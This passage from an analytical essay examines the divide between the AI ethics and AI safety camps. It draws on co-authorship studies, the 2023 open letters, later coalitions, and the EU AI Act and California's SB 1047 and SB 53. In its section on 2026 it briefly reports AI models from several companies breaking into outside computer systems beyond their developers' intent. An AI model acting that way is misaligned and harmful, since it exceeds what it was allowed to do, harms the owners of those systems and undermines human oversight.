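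Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is even larger among papers that engage seriously with the other field. Of the 47 ethics papers that do, 26 confront safety research and 21 build a bridge to it. Of the 44 safety papers that do, 6 confront ethics research and 38 build a bridge to it.

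This does not prove that the ethics camp is angrier, because ethics conferences publish critical essays alongside technical work, whereas a safety researcher is more likely to attack the other camp in a blog post. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their collection may miss arguments on social media and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where safety researchers debate. A safety researcher who dismisses AI ethics as trivial may also never mention it.

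Even the 163 papers in the rarer groups contain little outright rejection. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, coded 1,254 positions in these papers on particular risks and remedies. It classed 71% as endorsing, 26% as accepting with conditions, and 1.4% as contesting. No human independently checked this coding, and researchers tend to write more about what they favour than what they oppose. The papers also come from people who chose to write for publication, and many had to satisfy reviewers.

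### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration instead of content. They took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, used keywords to label each one as safety only, ethics only or both, and linked any two who had co-written a paper.

Their best-known result, that 83.1% of co-authorship links stay within one field, covers fewer of these authors than it seems to. They also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay within their own field. If there are 100 links between the fields, those percentages imply about 277 links among safety researchers and 214 among ethics researchers. That puts 491 of 591 links within one field, which is 83.1%. The figures fit exactly if the calculation leaves out every link involving an author who has used both kinds of keywords, and about half of the authors have.

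A researcher who often works with the other field will probably start to use its vocabulary and then drop out of the calculation, so the 83.1% figure overstates how separate the whole network is. It is still well above chance. If the network's 1,233 safety-only and 1,003 ethics-only authors had chosen co-authors from this group at random, about 51% of their links would have stayed within one field.

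Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of these chains, which suggests that contact between the fields depends on a few dozen people. But every co-authorship network has a few people with very many collaborators, and many chains would run through them even without rival camps.

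To allow for this, Roytburg and Miller built two kinds of artificial network, known as null models. In one they kept all the links but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. In the other they kept each person's number of collaborators but changed who those collaborators were. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Chains between the fields that pass through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired links |
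|---|---|---|---|
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

Most of the concentration remains when the labels are meaningless. The division between safety and ethics accounts for about 5 of the 58 percentage points and less than 2 of the 88, which are statistically significant but small differences. The larger gap between the real network and the rewired one shows that AI researchers work in clusters, which could be based on universities, companies or topics.

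Roytburg and Miller call the contact between the fields fragile because the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero when they removed the 100 best-connected authors. But the share also fell to zero in both kinds of artificial network. The top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected presumably removes nearly all of them.

The distances between researchers also suggest a modest separation. A chain of co-authors connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But according to the appendix to the Roytburg and Miller preprint, only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are that close, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from one another than from safety researchers, which a conflict between the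 camps would not explain. At seven steps, pairs across the two fields are about as well connected as pairs within one field.

All of this depends on sorting papers by keyword, which is imperfect. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords alone had a false-positive rate of 41.3% and the ethics keywords 56%. A language model then screened out irrelevant papers, and its judgments matched those of human annotators more than 90% of the time. But the keywords determine which of the relevant papers count as safety and which as ethics, and the two lists overlap in meaning. For example, "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics one.

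Co-authorship is also a poor measure of hostility, since people in different fields, such as chemists and economists, rarely write papers together even when they aren't hostile. But there is some evidence that separation and hostility go together. In the Colorado dispute, people whose important contacts were mostly on one side tended to score higher on the index of conflict attitudes. Each extra point on a nine-point scale of one-sidedness was associated with 1.39 times the odds of a higher score. Weible and Heikkila surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether one-sided contacts make people feel more conflict or whether people in conflict avoid the other side.

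### Indifference or hostility?

In research papers, the camps are usually indifferent to each other. In public they often seem openly hostile, with one side calling the other a cult and the other complaining of gatekeeping. Bristow and colleagues report that tensions between the camps first attracted wide attention in an exchange over the 2023 pause letter, when some of the most deeply felt criticism came from other people trying to reduce AI's harm to society.

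It would be a mistake to average high and low levels of conflict and call the result moderate. In the toy model of the upside-down U, suppose half the people in the two camps are at a conflict level of 0.1 and half are at 0.9. The average is 0.5, where learning in the model peaks at 0.25. But nobody is at 0.5, and learning at both 0.1 and 0.9 is only 0.09, little more than a third of the learning predicted from the average.

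Even among the papers, how intense the conflict looks depends heavily on which ones we count. Confrontational papers make up 0.9% of the whole collection but 35% of those that engage seriously with the other field. A critic who reads only papers about the dispute will find it fierce, even though the same critic may read a hundred papers picked at random without noticing it.

The same thing happens in other policy fields. *The distribution of conflict and attention across energy infrastructure* points out that researchers have mostly studied contentious disputes that attract public or media attention, so nobody knows what proportion of decisions are contentious. *Comparing policy conflict on electricity transmission line siting* avoids this problem by examining every transmission line completed or under construction in the United States in 2017 and 2018. Most involved low or moderate conflict,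 probably less than people would expect from the news.

There are several possible reasons why researchers might ignore the other camp in their papers while the public argument is hostile, and they have different implications for learning. The simplest is that most researchers may be busy with technical problems while a small number of campaigners, executives and commentators argue in public. The Colorado survey gives this some support. Each additional political activity multiplied the odds of a higher score for conflict attitudes by 1.19, so someone who had done all eight would have about 3.4 times the odds of someone who had done only one. If the AI camps are similar, people who only write papers probably feel the conflict less than people who campaign. Calming the campaigners would then do little to help most researchers learn from the other field, because they would still need a reason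 to read its work.

The same researcher might also write a neutral paper and then mock the other camp on social media. Some effective altruists say in online discussions that the camps talk to each other mostly on Twitter (now X), and that most of the hostility there comes from the ethics side. The second claim is consistent with the finding that ethics papers are more often confrontational, but it comes from people who feel attacked. If they are right about where the camps talk, the studies of papers have missed the main place where the camps could learn from each other or refuse to.

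A third possibility is that hostility causes some of the silence. A young researcher who has watched colleagues being insulted may decide never to mention the other camp. Her papers would count as disengaged, at the low end of the curve, even though she is silent because conflict is high. A calmer debate might make a big difference to her, but it would make almost none to a colleague who has never thought about the other field.

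### The missing measurement

To decide between these explanations, we would have to ask people in both camps how threatened they feel by each other and what it would take for them to compromise. No published survey appears to do this. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes closest. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) It surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety research, their beliefs about the risks, and how different arguments changed their views. But it divided them into safety researchers, academics and people in industry, with no separate group for the ethics camp, and its questions were about AI, not about the people in the other camp.

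Studies of social media don't measure the intensity of the conflict either. *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations* (2024) analyzed posts about the 2023 pause letter. Software that scored the posts' emotional tone missed a change in the conversation that the researchers could see, so they tracked the words "risk", "danger" and "harm" instead. Both camps use all three words, so counting them doesn't show how the camps treat each other. *Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (2024) traces which topics came up in Twitter discussions of AI ethics between 2015 and 2022, but not who was arguing with whom.

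*AI discourse analyzed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used AI to sort material from Twitter, the newsletter platform Substack and two forums popular with the catastrophic-risk camp. The main disagreements it found were about the pace of progress, the main existential risk, the economy, geopolitical strategy and how hard alignment is. Most of these are disagreements within the catastrophic-risk camp.

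A survey like the one in Colorado would not be very difficult. Researchers could list several hundred people from conference programmes, legislative hearings, open letters and news reports, including campaigners as well as academics. They could ask each person how much the other camp's views and actions threaten their own work, and how much they threaten the public. To measure unwillingness to compromise, they could ask an ethics researcher whether she would devote more of an audit to tests for loss of control if an AI system had escaped its developers' control for a week. They could ask an extinction-risk researcher whether he would devote more of it to tests for discrimination if a widely used hiring system had rejected thousands of qualified people because of their race.

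The survey would be more useful if the researchers set the cut-offs in advance and repeated it with the same people. Half of those invited might not reply, as in Colorado, and people who are tired of the conflict may be the least likely to answer. Weible and Heikkila suggest news coverage as an alternative. It gives a less complete picture of what people think, but it can show how a conflict has changed over many years.

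The answers about threat would be the most informative, especially from people who never mention the other camp in their papers. If those people reported little threat, their silence would mostly be due to indifference, but if they reported a lot, many of them would be avoiding a fight.

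## Has the conflict risen and fallen over time?

Public hostility between the two camps seems to have grown from the mid-2010s, peaked in 2023 and then eased somewhat, though the camps may also have started taking less notice of each other. Nobody has surveyed them about each other, so the conflict can't be plotted year by year. The best substitute is their papers, open letters, replies and lists of signatories.

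| Period | What marks its start | Public hostility | Attention to the other camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020 | Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Low to moderate | Low |
| December 2020 to early 2023 | Google dismisses Timnit Gebru | Rising | Rising |
| March to autumn 2023 | The pause letter | Highest | Highest |
| Late 2023 to mid-2026 | A joint letter on present and future harms | Lower, but not low | Probably lower |
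| Since July 2026 | AI models break into outside systems | Unclear | Unclear |

These ratings are rough judgements about people who argue in public, not the majority who never mention the other camp. The evidence for the 2023 boundary is good, but the others are less certain.

### Early quarrels and the first attempts at peace

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) gives two reasons why the disagreement became prominent in the 2010s. First, deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, was spreading into medicine and self-driving cars, which gave people present problems to worry about and made superintelligence seem less far-fetched. Second, Bostrom's 2014 book and warnings from celebrities drew a burst of attention to the long-term danger, and people who cared more about existing AI objected.

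One of them was Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, who made the distraction claim in *The New York Times* in 2016, more than six years before the pause letter. Baum reports that many speakers at White House events on AI that year also wanted to put short-term concerns first. He describes the debate as "sometimes bitter".

However, many people on Crawford's side did not belong to the AI ethics camp. According to Baum, most AI researchers focused on existing systems because they considered speculation about distant ones unscientific and feared it would damage their reputations. Andrew Ng, who builds AI systems, compared worrying about future AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The bitterness of 2016 therefore only partly reflects the present conflict.

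Baum proposed a different division, between people who develop AI for the benefit of society and people who develop it for its own sake. This would have put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side. An earlier article, Baum (2016), gives an example of research that would serve both camps. Engineers might want a drone to spare civilians when it attacks terrorists, and might one day want a superintelligence to trade shares without attacking anyone. Either machine would have to pursue its goal without doing damage.

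Others made similar attempts. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. It argued that people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies, which could shape that future, and that people worried about the present could use the other group's forecasts. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) proposed that members of a single "AI ethics and society community" say separately how capable they expected AI to be, what effects concerned them, and how certain and how extreme those effects were.

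When Stix and Maas proposed their incompletely theorized agreement in *Bridging the Gap* in January 2021, they still saw only a "fuzzy split" and thought people might be overstating it. But they warned that believing in a division can help create one, and that public quarrels could make policymakers treat the researchers as competing interest groups. They thought this had happened in nanotechnology, where a public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 left people with a caricature of the field.

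These papers show that researchers noticed a division and thought they could mend it. But Baum, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Maas all worked at institutes that study catastrophic risks, so most of the invitations came from that camp and provide little evidence of how the other felt.

### After Google dismissed Timnit Gebru

In December 2020 Google dismissed Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models whose authors included Emily Bender. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. The paper appeared the following March. According to Stanford HAI's *Ethical AI Requires Institutional and Structural Change*, Gebru concluded that talking about fairness achieves nothing if institutions don't let people work on it. She later founded DAIR, outside the industry.

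It isn't obvious why this should have damaged relations with the catastrophic-risk camp, which did not dismiss her. Perhaps the dismissal made ethics researchers more suspicious of anyone who worked comfortably inside an AI company, as many safety researchers did. Bristow and colleagues report a similar complaint from some ethics researchers, who say that companies penalized people for raising present harms and now invest heavily in the other camp's concerns.

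The evidence that relations got worse comes from comparing earlier and later accounts. In January 2021 Stix and Maas saw a fuzzy split. In 2022 Gebru attacked effective altruism's version of AI safety in *Wired*, and that November Scott Aaronson said the two communities despised each other. But effective altruists were also putting more money into AI safety during those years, which could have caused resentment even if Google had not dismissed Gebru in December 2020. These documents would fit a turning point in early 2022 almost as well as one at the time of her dismissal.

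### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

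The letter's first footnote cites *Stochastic Parrots* as evidence that AI poses profound risks. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell publicly rejected the letter within days. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their reply. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks, which they said they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

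DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

Other criticism was more personal. Mitchell told Reuters that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that ignoring present harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies how AI affects society, made the distraction claim. In AI Now's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she also says the letter overlooks the likely dominance of Google and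 Microsoft and the threat to creative workers' jobs.

The two sides disagreed more about the problem than about remedies. Both wanted more transparency and some way to hold companies responsible, and the letter even said that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide civilization's future. But the letter warned about machines that nobody could control, while its critics were worried about the people who controlled them. This was a disagreement about policy core beliefs, and the moderate-conflict hypothesis predicts little learning in such cases. The argument about who benefited probably made learning even less likely.

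Some people on the ethics side did sign, including Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for AI laws based on human rights. Roytburg and Miller say the two communities shared "broad support" for the moratorium, whereas *Measuring the Machine* reports outrage among ethics researchers. Both accounts could be accurate if the best-known critics were angrier than most of their colleagues, but we can't tell without a count of signatories by camp.

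The public seems to have been more sympathetic. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey of 2,407 Americans by the effective altruist group Rethink, in which 59% supported the 2023 letters.

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. The statement is a single sentence urging the world to treat extinction by AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no law or pause, which made it easier for company heads to sign.

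The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called the signatories a "historic coalition" that included ethicists. It also said it was crucial to address the harms people were already experiencing, but the one-sentence statement itself does not mention those harms.

Judging by job title and published work, only two of the first 50 signatories can easily be placed on the ethics side. One is Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who had co-written a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models and later studied the divide between the camps with Bálint Gyevnár. The other is Marian Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI. Google had dismissed Gebru, so Gebru's allies were unlikely to see Croak's signature as coming from their side. Neither Gebru nor Bender is among the 50, and Joanna Bryson called the statement regulatory interference.

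Bristow and colleagues say the tensions had existed for years but became more salient in 2023 and 2024 through media coverage, open letters and social media. The conflict may have become more visible without becoming more intense. ChatGPT had made AI a major news story, so journalists who would have ignored the quarrel in 2019 now asked both sides about it. We can be fairly confident that the public argument peaked in 2023, but the private dislike may have been just as strong in 2022.

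### Calmer, but not reconciled

In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms. They asked for three US policies to address both current and future harms of AI. The letter is a reasonable starting point for a calmer period, because the institute now had a partner from the ethics camp and gave present harms as much weight as future ones. But Encode Justice did not speak for the researchers who had rejected the pause letter.

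Researchers later launched the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body for both fields, and Roytburg and Miller addressed their study of co-authorship to its members. *Studying People to Study AI* cites several papers from 2023 to 2025 as attempts to map or close the gap. Such papers are weak evidence that the conflict had eased, because people write them when they think there is a gap to close, and the first group of bridging papers came just before relations got worse.

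In September 2024, Bristow and colleagues still feared that people would sort themselves into two fixed groups and lose the "surprising validators" who share some views with each side and can explain each side to the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote in 2026 that the relationship had grown "more complex and contentious" over the previous few years, which is evidence against a large fall in conflict.

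Loi and colleagues are more pessimistic. They wrote in their 2025 paper for AlgorithmWatch that near-term and long-term work could in theory inform each other, but that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" while longtermist frameworks dominate. They blame the longtermist practice of multiplying small risks by countless future lives. Their argument is calm and impersonal, unlike the exchange over the pause letter, but it leaves less room for compromise.

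The politeness may have come partly from ethics researchers having less to fear. According to Brookings, policymakers had turned away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit. An ethics researcher who worried in 2023 that extinction would dominate every summit would have had less reason to attack the other camp by then, even if she still thought little of its ideas.

### Did the old rivals sign the new statements?

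On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and until there was "strong public buy-in". In its 2023 pause letter, the institute had given the public no such say and wanted labs and independent experts to write the safety protocols. Ethics researchers who want democratic control of AI might find the new statement easier to accept.

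The statement has 134,015 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called its signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included religious leaders and public figures from the political left and right. The Future of Life Institute also listed Nobel laureates, AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and business leaders such as Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

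These descriptions cover professions, religions and political parties, so they don't show whether any signatories study problems such as biased hiring software. With so many signatures, some ethics researchers very probably signed, but nobody appears to have counted them. The statement is good evidence that opposition to superintelligence had spread beyond the catastrophic-risk camp, but not that the camp had reconciled with its old critics.

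*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is easier to analyze, because it displays the names of 42 organisations that support it. The Future of Life Institute, which is one of them, presents the declaration as a response to companies that replace people and concentrate power in unaccountable institutions. The ethics camp has worried about concentrated power for years. Sorting the organisations by main purpose, which is sometimes a matter of judgement, gives this result:

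| Kind of organisation | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | 3 | Center for AI and Digital Policy, AI Ethics and Governance Institute, Ethical Tech Project |
| Catastrophic risk | 8 | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI |
| Trade unions | 3 | American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA |
| Religious groups | 2 | Congress of Christian Leaders, G20 Interfaith Forum Association |
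| Child-safety, youth and family groups | 7 | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative, Institute for Family Studies |
| Others, mostly concerned with democracy, consumers or technology | 19 | Common Cause, Public Citizen, Center for Humane Technology |

Only 3 of the 42 belong to the ethics camp in the narrow sense. AI Now, DAIR, AlgorithmWatch and the Algorithmic Justice League are all missing. One of the three is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose president had already signed the pause letter in 2023, so its support doesn't show that a former opponent changed sides.

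A looser definition that included every group working on ethics-camp subjects might bring the total to about a dozen. It would add unions, which fight labour exploitation, and Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project, which oppose corporate power. But the count is meant to test whether the two camps have moved closer, and a signature from a teachers' union that was never part of their quarrel is not evidence of that. The count also leaves out individual signatories, who might include ethics researchers whose employers did not sign.

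The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents and says it wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its members plan to coordinate their policy work in American states, in Washington and abroad, and to run joint campaigns. Membership would therefore be better evidence of an alliance than signing a shared statement, which takes little effort.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is one of the founders, and the institute sits on the steering committee with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, Ergo Impact, Project Liberty and the philanthropic group Omidyar. None of the five works mainly on AI ethics, but Omidyar is a link to that field because it was among the ten foundations that promised money in 2023 for work on present harms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy is a member here too. Since the same ethics organisation keeps appearing,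 the catastrophic-risk camp seems to have kept an ally in the ethics camp without yet winning over its critics.

### Did the break-ins of 2026 change anything?

In the advocacy coalition framework, sudden events can change policy, as can learning and negotiation. Weible and Nohrstedt describe two kinds of event, shocks from outside the policy subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government, and events inside it, such as an oil spill in the subsystem for drilling regulation. Either kind can bring in new people, redirect money and public attention, or make members of a coalition doubt their own beliefs.

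All of this depends on how people interpret the event. After an oil spill, environmentalists may conclude that drilling is too dangerous, while the industry blames one careless operator. Both sides could become more certain of their views and angrier with each other.

Most earlier shocks in AI policy favoured the ethics camp's account of the problem. *Bridging the Gap* says that high-profile incidents of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance drove changes in policy. Its examples include opposition to discriminatory algorithms in Britain's visa system and a law on the use of AI in job interviews.

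Events in 2026 seemed to favour the catastrophic-risk camp. Between July and September, AI models from several companies broke into outside computer systems. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, where Margaret Mitchell had been chief ethics scientist when she criticized the pause letter. Safety researchers had long predicted that capable AI would pursue its goals in ways its developers did not intend, and the break-ins made that danger much harder to dismiss as imaginary.

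But an ethics researcher did not have to concede the larger argument. She could say that companies had built dangerous products, let them loose on other people's computers, and should answer for it. DAIR's 2023 claim that harms follow from what people and corporations do applies to a break-in as well as to a biased hiring decision. Each camp could therefore treat the same event as proof that it had been right.

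The break-ins also made it harder to defend one version of the hype charge, that AI is far less capable than its makers say. The other version, that the makers exaggerate for their own benefit, did not depend on that claim. For example, someone could accept that the models broke into outside systems and still agree with Ball's complaint in October 2026 about the industry's myth of its own genius.

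Calls from company leaders to slow down together had a similar effect. To a safety researcher, they suggested that the companies had finally accepted the danger. Someone who already suspected the companies of hype could hear another boast about their products' power, and someone who suspected regulatory capture could see a way for the leading firms to stop others from catching up.

So the accusation of hype persisted, and at least one commentator renewed it. There is no good evidence on whether conflict between the camps rose or fell overall. No study appears to have compared what ethics researchers wrote about the other camp before and after July 2026, and a handful of essays could simply reflect who happened to be publishing that month. Only five months have passed since the first break-in, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised judging changes in policy and belief over a decade or more.

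If the shock had reduced the conflict, we would expect organisations such as AI Now or DAIR to start signing statements with safety groups, or at least to discuss the break-ins without questioning those groups' motives. If it had intensified the conflict, we would expect more accusations that safety researchers were using the incidents to promote their employers. Either could happen without anyone changing their mind about extinction risk.

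### Less hostility or less attention?

Attacks can become rarer because people are less hostile or because they have stopped talking about each other. Suppose researchers publish 400 papers on AI ethics and safety in one year. Twenty seriously discuss the other camp, and ten of those attack it. A few years later there are again 400 papers, but only three attacks. If 20 papers still discuss the other camp, the hostile share has fallen from 50% to 15%, and the camps have become friendlier. If only six do, the hostile share is still 50%, and the camps are just as hostile but mostly ignore each other. (All of these numbers are invented.)

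Someone could do this calculation with the dataset Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published, but it would not settle much. Only 91 papers in the dataset engage seriously with the other field, and 32 of those are confrontational. That is an average of about four a year since 2018, so a change from five to three could easily be chance. They also stopped collecting papers on 9 July 2025, before the superintelligence statement and what followed.

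The open letters give some reason to think that attention to the conflict fell. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited ethics researchers, who responded within days. By 2026 it was gathering support from unions, churches and parents, who could make its campaign look broad without help from its old critics. The catastrophic-risk camp also faced a more powerful opponent in the Trump administration, which was attacking effective altruism. Both changes probably gave the camp less reason to keep replying to Gebru.

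But hostility probably fell too, at least for some people. Members of the two camps had to work together on the joint letter with Encode Justice and the new professional association, so they were doing more than ignoring each other. Torres, however, was still calling effective altruism a dangerous cult in 2026. Average hostility may have fallen because newcomers and moderates get along, while the people who fought in 2023 feel much as they did then.

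For testing the moderate-conflict hypothesis, a reasonable ranking of the periods from most to least hostile is 2023, then 2021 and 2022, then late 2023 to mid-2026, then the years before Gebru's dismissal. The hypothesis predicts that the camps learned little from each other in 2023, when they were angriest, and little before 2020, when most of their members had no reason to listen. It also predicts that any learning happened mostly after 2023, and only where the camps were still paying attention to each other.

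## Have the camps worked together on particular bills?

The two camps have supported the same measures several times but have rarely campaigned for them together. On American bills about catastrophic risk, the catastrophic-risk camp's partners have mostly been unions, women's organisations and children's groups. AI Now and DAIR, two of the best-known AI ethics institutes, are not on the lists of supporters for the California bills.

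Some of this cooperation was defensive, meaning the partners wanted to stop something they all disliked. A constructive alliance tries to get a new rule adopted, so its partners also have to agree on what it should be.

### General-purpose AI in the EU

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI systems mainly according to their use. That left a gap for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can adapt to many tasks. As the Mozilla Foundation explains, the draft effectively exempted their original developers from several requirements. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applicants could have faced strict rules that the model's developer would have avoided.

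In April 2023 some of the ethics camp's leading figures asked the EU to close the gap. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now, Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna of DAIR, and several others wrote a policy brief, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (2023), which 57 people and institutions signed. It begins with the "hype" surrounding new language models and image generators. According to the AI Now Institute, the group wanted the Act to apply to a wide range of technologies so that it would not become outdated. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch, which joined the call, said that companies developing these systems should not be able to pass on responsibility for how people use them.

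The Future of Life Institute (2023) also wanted a broad definition, but for partly different reasons. In a position paper that July, it argued that the law was too focused on ChatGPT and should also cover systems that could plan over long periods or act, for example by creating dangerous chemicals. It named threats to elections and the information environment as well as to global security.

Gebru had publicly rejected the institute's pause letter weeks before her brief appeared, but the two sides wanted the same change to the AI Act, and lawmakers were hearing from both. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that shortly after the brief came out, members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI and cited the pause letter. The final Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk".

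The camps lobbied in parallel. They agreed about whom the law should cover, which is a secondary belief, but continued to disagree about its purpose.

### California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 was a harder test because the catastrophic-risk camp helped write it. One sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement. The other sponsors were the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

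The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm and to take precautions against it, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Developers would also have needed the ability to shut their models down and would have faced outside audits, according to a later analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

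The bill's sponsors had different reasons for supporting it. In an early analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee quotes Economic Security California Action's complaint that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to computing power and large models. The version before the committee would have made such companies publish their prices and treat customers fairly. It would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

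The Future of Life Institute also worried about corporate power, telling the committee that private donations to CalCompute could lead to regulatory capture and that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". Critics in the ethics camp had been making the same arguments against the companies, and sometimes against the safety groups close to those companies.

Most of the 41 supporters on the committee's list were safety groups, AI companies and investors. Perhaps only two had roots in AI ethics: Encode Justice and ForHumanity, which promotes independent audits of AI. The only union was a district council of iron workers. Neither AI Now nor DAIR was listed, but that does not mean they opposed the bill, since an organisation can support a bill without registering, or decide not to spend time on it.

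By September 2024, when the bill had reached Governor Gavin Newsom, it had much broader support. The Verge's *Actors union and women’s groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) describes letters of support from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, which helps elect progressive women. The Service Employees International Union and the Latino Community Foundation also supported the bill.

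Some of these groups connected catastrophic risks to the people they represent. NOW argued that a disaster would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable, and she repeated this criticism of the industry after the veto in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*. SAG-AFTRA mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks, but also the deepfake pornography and theft of likenesses that its members had already suffered. ParentsTogether Action (2024) compared AI to social media, where parents were always trying to catch up with new dangers.

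SB 1047 would have done little about deepfakes or social media, so these groups probably supported it partly as a precedent. Some also joined a letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. He signed AB 2013 but vetoed SB 1047.

Several organisations that shared the ethics camp's concerns had objected to the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, offered to support it if legislators amended it. The group liked CalCompute, which it thought would promote competition and fairness, but called the rules for developers "abstract and confusing".

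Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, to express concern. When the bill reached Newsom, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) asked him to pursue alternatives that addressed "concrete AI risks" without harming open-source software. People from Mozilla and Hugging Face had helped lead the 2023 brief in Brussels, so these organisations were not against regulating developers in general. But a law about preventing disasters threatened people who distribute open models, because they can't easily control what others do with a model they have given away. Their objection may have had more to do with open source than with any dislike of the catastrophic-risk camp.

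Others made a claim close to the distraction claim. CalChamber (2024), California's main business lobby, publicised a letter in which the Democratic congresswoman Zoe Lofgren called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". Newsom objected that it ignored "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments" or uses sensitive data, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Many ethics researchers think about regulation this way, but it is unclear how much this thinking influenced him. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several large investors had also lobbied against the bill, and his veto message warned against waiting for a catastrophe before acting.

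### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It mainly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models above a computing threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

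SB 53 is limited to catastrophic harm at least as strictly as SB 1047 was. To count as catastrophic under the bill, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with little human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes hiring discrimination, even by a system that rejected ten thousand qualified women.

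Even so, the committee's list of supporters includes more of the ethics camp and its allies than the early list for SB 1047. It names 54 organisations, counting three entries for Encode as one. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and TechEquity Action supported the bill, as did Oakland Privacy, SEIU California, the state's labour federation and several groups that campaign for children's safety online. The list also includes the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Redwood Research, which works on controlling AI. Only about a dozen names are on both lists. AI Now and DAIR are again missing.

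The two lists exaggerate how much the coalition grew between 2024 and 2025 because they come from different stages of the legislative process. The Senate committee compiled its SB 1047 list early, before SEIU, NOW and SAG-AFTRA had joined, while the SB 53 list dates from days before the legislature finished with the bill.

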